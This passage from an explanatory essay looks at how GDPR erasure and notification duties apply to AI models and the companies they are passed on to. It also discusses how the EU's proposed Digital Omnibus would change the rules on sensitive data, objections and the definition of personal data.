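Advertisers may have bought John's label, and sister companies may use the fine-tuned model. Under Article 19, the company normally has to tell them about the erasure and, if John asks, tell him who they are. CNIL recommends that companies prepare for this by logging who downloads a dataset and using a licence that requires deletions to be passed on. After retraining, the company should send out the new version of the model and, if necessary, require recipients by contract to use only an up-to-date version.

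Each recipient then has to decide whether it must delete its own copy. An advertiser that uses the label for marketing has to stop if John objects. He may have to send that objection to the advertiser himself, because Article 19 requires the company to tell recipients about the erasure but does not specify what they must do.

The duties depend on how the company distributed the model, as Graßhoff and colleagues set out:

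- **It runs the model itself and others only send questions.** It has to update one copy.
- **It gave the model to known recipients.** Article 19 applies, and the work is mostly sending large files. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so sending it to 500 recipients means moving 70 terabytes.
- **It published the model.** Article 17(2) requires only reasonable steps to inform other controllers, taking account of technology and cost. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, so telling all of them is close to impossible. Nothing comparable to Article 17(2) exists for correcting data.

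The greater difficulty is that recipients change what they receive. A sister company may fine-tune the assistant on its own customers and pass the result to a call centre, which combines it with a speech model. Graßhoff and colleagues call such descendants "models in the dark", because people in the chain usually know only those they got the model from or passed it to. John talks to the call centre and has never heard of the sister company, but whatever the first model memorised about him may still be in the call centre's model.

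Sending an updated model along the chain does not solve this. The call centre can't just swap in the new version, because its own model combines the old one with other material. It would have to fine-tune and combine again, and everyone after it would have to redo their own work too. Each update can also expose people, as the lender's new median did. Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that published models include an update mechanism, as ordinary software does, but they admit that enforcement would be weak once people hold the weights.

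The chain is less of an obstacle to erasing an inference than to erasing memorised text. Each company that bought the label "gamer" holds it as a row in a table and can delete that row. The company selling the labels can best protect John by selling fewer of them and recording who bought them.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would amend several of the rules that govern this request. The Commission says the package would save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

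The most relevant part of the Commission's proposal would add an exception for developing and operating AI to Article 9, which restricts the use of sensitive data. Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If they found some anyway, in the training data or in the model, they would have to remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, they would instead have to protect the data so that the system does not use it in its outputs or disclose it to others.

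Suppose John mentioned his diabetes in a chat. The company tries to screen out such messages before fine-tuning but misses his. When it discovers the mistake, it has to remove the message. If the model has memorised the message, removing it could require retraining. If retraining would be disproportionate, a good filter would be enough.

That third step would write into law, for sensitive data, much of what CNIL now reaches by interpretation. It would also be hard to reconcile with Medina's opinion, because the step allows data to remain in the model as long as nobody outside sees them. The proposal doesn't change Article 17, so John could still ask for erasure, but he could no longer argue that the company had no lawful exception for holding the data. Because the duty to remove data begins only when the developer finds them, the developer has little reason to look. And if the law accepts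 a filter for a diagnosis, developers will argue that it must also accept one for less sensitive data, such as a taste in games.

A separate new article would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI, unless another law requires consent or the person's interests prevail. It would also give people an unconditional right to object, which would help John because the company could no longer answer his objection with compelling grounds of its own. The effect on a model the company had already trained is less clear. Article 17 lists objections under Article 21 as a ground for erasure, but not objections under the new article, so John would probably have to argue that keeping his data after he objected was unlawful.

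The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Information would not have been personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. That would have contradicted part of the CJEU's ruling on the comments passed to Deloitte. A company that published a model or sold coded labels could also have refused requests like John's more easily. The Council of the EU dropped this change from its position of 21 October 2026.

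The Council's position is still friendly to developers. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*, a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, sums it up as more AI training and less data protection. The same site covered a European Trade Union Institute study whose researchers think the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data protection rights. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, adds that the Commission made its proposal without a full impact assessment.

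The European Parliament has not settled the matter. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026), which sorts them by whether they strengthen or weaken privacy. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website with the same purpose, gives the Greens a score of +17 and the Social Democrats and the Left +12 each. These scores reflect the judgement of campaigners for strict privacy rules. They show which groups lean towards keeping the present protections, but not which amendments have a majority.
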